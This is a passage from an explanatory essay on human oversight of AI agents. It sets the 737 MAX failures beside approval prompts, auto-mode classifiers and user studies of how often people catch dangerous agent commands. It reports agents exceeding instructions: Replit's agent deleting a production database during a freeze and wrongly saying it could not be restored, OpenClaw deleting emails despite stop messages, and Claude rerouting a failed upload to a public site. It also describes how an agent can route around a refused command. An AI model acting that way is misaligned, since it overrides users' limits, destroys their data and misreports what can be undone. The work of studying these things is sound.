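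Boeing also rewrote the runaway stabilizer procedure. It now covers movement that is "not appropriate for flight conditions" as well as continuous movement, so a command that stops and starts fits the description. Pilots memorize new steps for controlling speed with the thrust levers and relieving column forces with electric trim, which address problems the Ethiopian crew had. But these steps give pilots more to remember, and the experiments give reason to doubt how well pilots recall such steps.

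After the redesign, a bad sensor still sets off the other alarms, so the safety case still relies on pilots to work out which instruments to trust. An independent board reviewed the new design for the FAA and found it safe. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board also asked Boeing to give the IAS DISAGREE alert an appropriate priority, to help busy pilots decide what to do first. That request was still open when the MAX returned to service. The board did not make it a condition of the return, partly because earlier 737s had flown more than 190 million hours without the MCAS features.

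## What approval prompts assume about the person approving

Judging whether to rely on a person requires knowing what that person is supposed to do. Pilots facing a false MCAS command at least had a clear job, which was to trim back and, if the movement returned, cut off the motor. "Human oversight" of an AI agent can mean any of four jobs, and someone who does one of them well may be badly placed to do another.

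### Four jobs called human oversight

| Job | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it | Manual mode in Claude Code |
| Approving a plan | Accepts or rejects a description of the work before the agent starts | Plan mode in Claude Code |
| Watching | Follows the agent as it works and stops it if something goes wrong | "Watch mode" in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent |
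| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the finished changes and keeps, corrects or undoes them | Checking an agent's code before adding it to a product |

Approving a plan takes far fewer decisions than approving each action. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and writes a proposal, but normally cannot edit the source code until the developer accepts it. The developer can read the proposal in one sitting and judge the work as a whole. But a plan describes what Claude intends to do, and a line such as "remove leftover files and rerun the tests" doesn't identify the files. According to Anthropic, a developer who accepts a plan can choose to approve each edit by hand or to let the work start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer.

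Watching is the closest of the four to what the MAX pilots had to do, because the agent acts first and the person has to notice. OpenAI requires users to supervise ChatGPT agent on certain websites. Users can also pause or stop it at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits actions that a developer can undo, such as edits to code. Claude Code has a setting that accepts file edits without asking, which Anthropic recommends to developers who prefer to inspect changes "after the fact". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, advises developers to review Codex's changes as they would any other proposed code. A later review can't recall a sent email or a leaked password.

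### What companies, standards and the law claim

Anthropic has claimed most plainly that asking people to approve each action is safe. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced auto mode, describes asking before every file write and command as "a safe default", but gives no evidence of how people respond to the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* repeats that the prompts keep users safe, but adds that people stop paying close attention and accept 93% of them.

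An approval rate can't show whether people refuse dangerous commands, because most of the commands they saw may have deserved approval. To test that, researchers have to show people dangerous commands and count the refusals. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Paid testers refused a planted dangerous command less than one time in seven, and the company used the result to argue for auto mode. It had called the prompts safe before it published any such test.

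OpenAI's claims are more modest. The *Operator System Card*, which covers OpenAI's earlier agent for using websites, lists "confirmation prompts before critical actions" alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring, so less depends on the prompts than if they were the only protection. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI similarly lists user confirmations and watch mode among its safeguards and warns that they don't remove all risk. In neither case does OpenAI say how often a user would spot a bad purchase or a bad email. The Codex documentation also explains in detail when Codex asks for approval, but not how well people answer.

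OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users approve commands "without fully understanding the consequences", because of lack of expertise, fatigue or both. However, they measured an automatic reviewer, not the users. Part of their evaluation compared the reviewer's decisions with actions that users had already approved, to see how often it would get in the way. This is a reasonable measure of convenience, but if a tired user had approved something dangerous, blocking it would have looked like an inconvenience.

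The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a technical standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools such as databases and calendars, also recommends human oversight. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MUST marks a requirement. MCP uses MUST when it limits the characters a developer may put in certain header names, but it only recommends having a human in the loop.

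The standard leaves the form of the approval to each application. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the November 2025 version, which says applications "MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That version acknowledged that MCP itself could not enforce this. Either wording can at most give someone the chance to refuse, and the standard offers no evidence of how people use that chance.

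#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, legally requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, though being aware of a bias is a fairly weak protection against it.

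For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule sets how many people must check a match, but not how accurate they must be. Article 14 has counterparts to most of the conditions safety engineers use for crediting a human action, including signs the person can interpret and controls that work. But it does not require that even slow people can finish in time, and it sets no success rate for a developer to demonstrate.

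Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, a much smaller group than the products described as having a "human in the loop". According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but a coding agent on a developer's laptop normally would not.

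It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU product safety law | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

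One reason the European Union gave for its amendments was that the technical standards were late. Those standards are supposed to help developers comply, so they could determine how much the word "effectively" requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people press it when they should.

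### Five assumptions inside one approval

An approval prompt prevents harm only if all of the following are true:

- The prompt appears for the dangerous action.
- The person reads it.
- The person understands the command and what it will do in this particular setting.
- The person is willing to refuse.
- Refusing prevents the harm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of these five assumptions holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The prompt would then stop about 59% of dangerous actions (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), even though no single step looks unreliable.

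### The same command in two repositories

Git is a program that developers use to record successive versions of a project. Once a developer has committed a file, meaning saved it to the record, git can restore it. Git has no copy of an untracked file, which is one the developer never added to git. The command `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, except those the developer has told git to ignore.

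An agent trying to fix a failing test might decide that stray files are the cause and propose this command. In one repository, the only untracked files are temporary output from the last test run, which the developer can recreate in a minute. In another, they include a new part of the program that the developer has been writing for three days. The command would delete that work, and git couldn't restore it.

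In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt would normally appear in both repositories unless the developer had written a rule allowing such commands. Many developers have written broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Trębacz and colleagues found one Codex user whose settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no restrictions or prompts.

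Under the default that OpenAI recommends for repositories, Codex runs commands in the project folder automatically and asks only when it needs to go outside the folder or use the network. By that description, it could run `git clean -fd` in either repository without a prompt, though a stricter setting makes it ask before destructive git commands. The default relies on a sandbox, a barrier that the operating system enforces around the folder. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer well, but it doesn't protect the valuable files in the second repository, because they are inside the folder.

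Outside tools raise a similar problem. Codex always asks for approval before a tool call that the tool's maker has labeled destructive, but a careless or dishonest maker could leave the label off and perhaps avoid the prompt. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted source.

Even if the prompt appears and the developer reads and understands `git clean -fd`, they can't tell from the text what would be deleted, because it is identical in the two repositories. They have to look in the folder, for example by running `git clean -nd`, which lists what the command would delete without deleting it.

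The agent's own explanation may not help, since an agent that has mistaken three days' work for junk will describe it as junk. Anthropic lists honest mistakes of this kind, such as taking a shared resource for one used only in testing, among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. In auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewing model so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", but a person answering an approval prompt has usually just read those messages.

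The reviewing model also gets information that the person has to look up. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Anthropic has Claude Code run `git status` and tell the reviewing model whether there is any. By default, that model assumes that `git clean -fd` would discard something and blocks it. Both repositories contain untracked files, so it would probably block the command in both. Only the developer knows that the files in one of them are worthless, which is the best argument for asking a person, if that person looks.

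Whether someone is willing to refuse is harder to judge from an example. The developer wants the test fixed, and refusing the agent's fix means finding another. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse in general. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted.

If the developer does refuse, the agent may look for another way to clear the files. When Claude Code is set to accept file edits, Anthropic's list of commands that run without a prompt includes `rm`, the ordinary delete command, within the project folder, but not `git clean`. A developer could therefore refuse `git clean` and never be asked about `rm`. Claude has made a similar switch at Anthropic after a technical failure rather than a refusal. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same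 report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards would be a poor safeguard here, because developers usually do this with `git diff`, which compares versions of tracked files and wouldn't show that an untracked file was missing.

OpenAI recommends committing everything before handing the project to Codex, and committing often after that. This avoids most of the trouble, because `git clean -fd` has nothing to delete when the folder has no untracked files. Like Boeing's later limit on stabilizer movement, it makes a wrong response less harmful, but it depends on the developer remembering to commit.

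### The time it takes to answer

Looking in the folder takes time, and the developer has to do this many times a day. According to Anthropic, developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily because of prompts. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. The times per prompt below are assumptions.

| Time per prompt | Total for 200 prompts | Share of the day |
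|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 3.5% |
| 10 seconds | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 6.9% |
| 20 seconds | 1 hour 6 minutes 40 seconds | 13.9% |

The totals leave out the time it takes to return to the interrupted work. Five seconds is enough to recognize a familiar command, and twenty may be enough to list the files that `git clean` would delete and skim their names. Reading a downloaded script takes minutes, and at two minutes per prompt the day's total would be 6 hours 40 minutes.

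Sandboxing an agent reduces the number of approval prompts but doesn't eliminate them. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Answering them at ten seconds each would have taken two hours. An automatic reviewer handled them instead and refused seven.

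A sensible developer would therefore check most prompts quickly and a few carefully. Giving 190 prompts five seconds each and the other ten two minutes each takes about 36 minutes a day, which many people would accept. But the developer has to pick those ten after five seconds with each prompt, and in the git example, a developer can't tell from five seconds with the prompt which repository is at risk.

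## How often people catch a dangerous agent action

A developer who spends five seconds on most prompts is relying on the dangerous ones to stand out. Researchers measure whether they do with the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or program, refuses.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

For a test it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

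Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The automatic check, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
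|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. If a person and the check had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Because six is a small number, a repeat of the study might plausibly put the testers' share anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, the two together would stop only about 90%.

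A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. If the testers had refused the commands that the check missed as often as they refused the others, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Those commands may have looked more harmless to people too. The 89.6% figure also depends on the assumption that people would behave the same way alongside a check. They might relax because something else is checking, or look harder if the check left them with fewer prompts.

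Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different testers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the people who reached 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, they might have been careless from the start.

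About 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it, so most of the problem existed before fatigue could have had much effect.

### Reasons for caution about the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change it was making to the product. It released the main counts but no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Nor can they tell whether the commands resembled the ones the check was built to block, a resemblance that would have favored the check.

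It also isn't clear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them "paid developers". A professional software tester may not know what a shell command does.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Approving a deletion in a throwaway environment isn't necessarily careless. Developers with their own work at stake could well do better. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers knew they were.

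The study also gave people little chance to use their main advantage over the check, which is knowing what they asked for, because testers hired for a study have few intentions of their own. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) would know at once that they had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

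Those 52 cases are a small sample, and Anthropic took some of them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. So they show that people catch some dangerous actions, but not how often. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations in person works only if people review much more carefully than the testers did.

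A catch rate is also incomplete without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous action. In March, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the testers. If they refused safe commands about as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, 3% of the time, at least some of them were reacting to the danger.

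Anthropic also studied sessions from May and June 2026 in which people worked on their own projects. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

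This answers part of the objection about stakes, but it is weaker evidence in other ways. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed or done different kinds of work. Anthropic also looked only at flagged sessions, and the way its pipeline chooses them could explain part of the gap.

### Why an approval rate says little

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code in March 2026 and 97% in August. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same kinds of users and prompts, and Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions by August.

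Neither figure can show how many dangerous actions people caught, because the approval rate depends on three quantities:

*approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]*

Here *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous prompts that people catch, and *f* is the share of safe prompts that people refuse. Suppose three developers each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous.

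| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safe actions refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Developers A and B have the same approval rate, although A caught every dangerous action and B caught none. Developer C, who made no mistakes, has the highest approval rate. When one prompt in 100 is dangerous, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point.

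Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts "reflexively", but the rate alone would be alarming only if dangerous actions were common. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, for example, users who refused 3% of all prompts could have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

The same ambiguity affects studies that follow reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's first tenth of reviews and the last.

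Over the same months, approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to the agents' code and inspected it less. But they did not measure the code's quality, which may have improved because the companies updated the agents during the study. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

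*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". Approval rates don't measure detection, intervention or recovery.

### Developers who turn the prompts off

Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates of what they think of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of them had written at least one of the broad rules described earlier. In addition, 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of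 interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Developers catch none of the dangerous commands these settings cover, because no prompt appears. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, so that the check still applies to those commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In an overlapping group of 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One example was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Such reports leave out the times when a prompt worked, because a user who refuses a bad command has no loss to report. They therefore can't show how often people catch dangerous actions, but they do show that missing and uninformative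 prompts can both cause losses.

### Other experiments on catching bad actions

Researchers outside the companies that sell agents have also planted bad actions and measured how often people caught them. The catch rates were higher than Anthropic's, but people still missed many.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, each described in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

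How often people stopped the assistant depended heavily on the action. Only 21% of this group let it post publicly that the user was traveling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. The call may not have been a mistake, since some users might welcome it, so the catch rate in this study partly measures what people wanted.

In a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the required actions itself and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the person to decide. Although these people saw far fewer prompts, they blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the first group. The session was too short to show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

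A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most of the decisions as they came up, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them.

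*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on the software blog scalex.dev, covers far more decisions, collected in a less controlled way. It reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that accessed something outside the task, such as a file of passwords.

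The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand it.

Players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files in the game, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A developer who blocked that many safe commands at work would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

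In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review code that an agent has already written. They gave six programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew some Python. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the tests provided. In another two, the code visibly failed. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

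Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed little. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

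| Test | Reviewers | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with some Python | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in more than 40,000 game runs | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

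People caught problems most often where they were common and least often where they were rare. This is plausible, because someone who has just seen three threats expects a fourth. The game also told players that some commands would be threats, much as pilots in a simulator know that a failure is coming. But the tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity. For example, Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and Dissanayake's had minutes rather than seconds. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give similar people the same prompts and vary only how many were dangerous.

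Anthropic's test is probably the most like everyday use in how rarely dangerous actions appear, but probably none of the tests resembles everyday use in what the developer stands to lose.

### Habituation

Security researchers studied habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence, long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work. People pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them, and studies of Android phones found that many users neither noticed nor understood permission requests.

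Developers describe the same thing happening with agents. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents also seem to ration their attention, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

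That rationing would work well if the riskiest requests got the closest look, but a second survey gives reason to doubt that they do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often do so for at least one type.

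Developers who review agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Careful reviewers may be relying on the later code review to catch problems, but that review won't reveal that an action leaked a password.

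Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show causation, but it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read the prompts.

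Developers who inspected diffs of the agent's code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve an action.

Some inattention is deliberate, and it isn't always foolish. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 20 seconds, a developer would spend more than five and a half hours checking for each dangerous command that came up. Many people would decide that this is a poor use of their time, particularly if most of the damage could be undone, and those who began by checking everything would get almost no reward for it.

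A visible failure can make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice with the tasks could explain some of that rise. Developers at work are rarely told which prompts they should have refused.

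If prompts tire people, a company could prompt them less often or at better moments. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 people. Confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps, instead of only at the end, cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Those results concern speed and preference, and a faster arrangement could still let dangerous actions through.

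In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents that operate websites, under four oversight arrangements. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan. But planning was much less help in correcting a problematic action once it was under way and visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that the moment called for their judgment.

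## Stopping an agent that is already acting

When an agent runs without approval prompts, the person supervising it, like the MAX crews, has to notice trouble unasked and act in time.

### The time until the first irreversible step

For an agent, the time available to intervene runs from the first sign of trouble to the first step that nobody can undo. Sending an email and deleting the only copy of a file are such steps, but editing a file that git has recorded is not. Stopping the agent after that point can limit the damage but not prevent it.

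If an agent tidying a folder that has no backup wrongly deletes one file every 2 seconds, a person who needs 60 seconds to notice and reach the controls loses about 30 files. If the first deletion is also the first sign of trouble, the available time is zero, and even a very quick person loses at least one file. Saving every file with the safety margin of 2 that the NRC's panel suggested would require two minutes' warning before the first deletion.

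| Speed of deletion | Lost if the person takes 10 seconds | Lost if the person takes 60 seconds | Lost if the person takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file every 10 seconds | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| One file every 2 seconds | 5 | 30 | 300 |
| Ten files a second | 100 | 600 | 6,000 |
| One command that deletes the whole folder at once | Everything | Everything | Everything |

In the last row, no human response is fast enough, so only a check before the command or a copy of the files can help.

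Developers can give the person more time to notice a mistake. If the agent moves files to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, the person has 30 days instead of seconds. Developers can also cap the loss however slowly the person reacts, for example by making the agent pause after 20 deletions.

Stopping an agent can also leave problems to clean up. If the agent has renamed a column in a database but has not yet updated the program that reads it, the program may fail until somebody finishes or reverses the change. A process that the agent started on another machine may keep running after the agent has stopped. The person then also has to find out what the agent left running or unfinished, which adds to the completion time.

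### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report from The Register copied in the AI Incident Database. The agent still deleted a live database during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

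Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his trial, according to Tom's Hardware, and posted about it on July 18. The deletion was already complete, so he could not stop it. Watching more closely would probably not have helped much, since a command to delete a database usually finishes within seconds. The freeze was an instruction, which the model could fail to follow. A technical barrier would have helped, because a database can refuse changes from any account that lacks permission to make them.

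Lemkin may have had more time than he thought. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe the agent when it replied that it could not undo the deletion. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. If the guide was accurate, the deletion was reversible and the agent was wrong. A user who believed the agent and gave up could have lost the data permanently.

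### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, caught her AI agent deleting emails without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026), but on her main inbox the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

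Tom's Hardware reported that Yue twice told OpenClaw to stop, in different words each time, but the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. She described running "like I was defusing a bomb" to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw, where she shut down the processes.

She noticed the problem, understood it and knew what to do, so she met the conditions that the MAX crews found hardest. But she had no control that worked from where she was. Her messages could work only if the software passed them to the model promptly and the model then complied. Ending the process does not require the model to comply, but even a "stop" button of the kind that Article 14 describes is much less useful if it is only on the machine where the agent runs.

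The slower the agent was deleting emails, the more of them a working stop button on the phone would have saved. At one every two seconds, 200 deletions take 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which is plenty of time to press a button. If the agent deleted them in large batches, the first batch might have been gone before Yue finished reading the first message.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's explanation for why the agent began deleting emails. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier part. This process, called context compaction, can leave out an instruction, and Yue thought her main inbox was large enough to trigger it. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed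 one. If she was right about compaction, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to cause it.

The two cases, like other public reports of losses, show how an interruption can come too late or fail, but not how often either happens.

### How users supervise long runs

The best data on ordinary use come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The company examined millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code, where it could follow an agent's work from start to finish. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically.

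| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action run automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | More than 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

(A turn is one stretch of Claude's work, from the user's message until Claude stops.)

Experienced users therefore approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often. This is the best evidence that supervision can change form instead of disappearing. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned the prompts off can stop a bad step only by interrupting.

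The Decoder read the same results more skeptically, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom but do not step in much more often. Their interruption rate was only four percentage points higher, at about 9% compared with 5%, although that is nearly double. If people interrupted only the sessions that ran without prompts, and always at the same rate, doubling the share of such sessions from 20% to 40% would raise interruptions from 5% to 10%. The actual increase is therefore roughly what one would expect if users had changed how they supervise without becoming more or less watchful.

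Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful runs people stopped. Users also interrupt an agent because it is slow or because they have changed their minds. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users at the start. Anthropic cautions, in a passage that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that some of the shift may reflect users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

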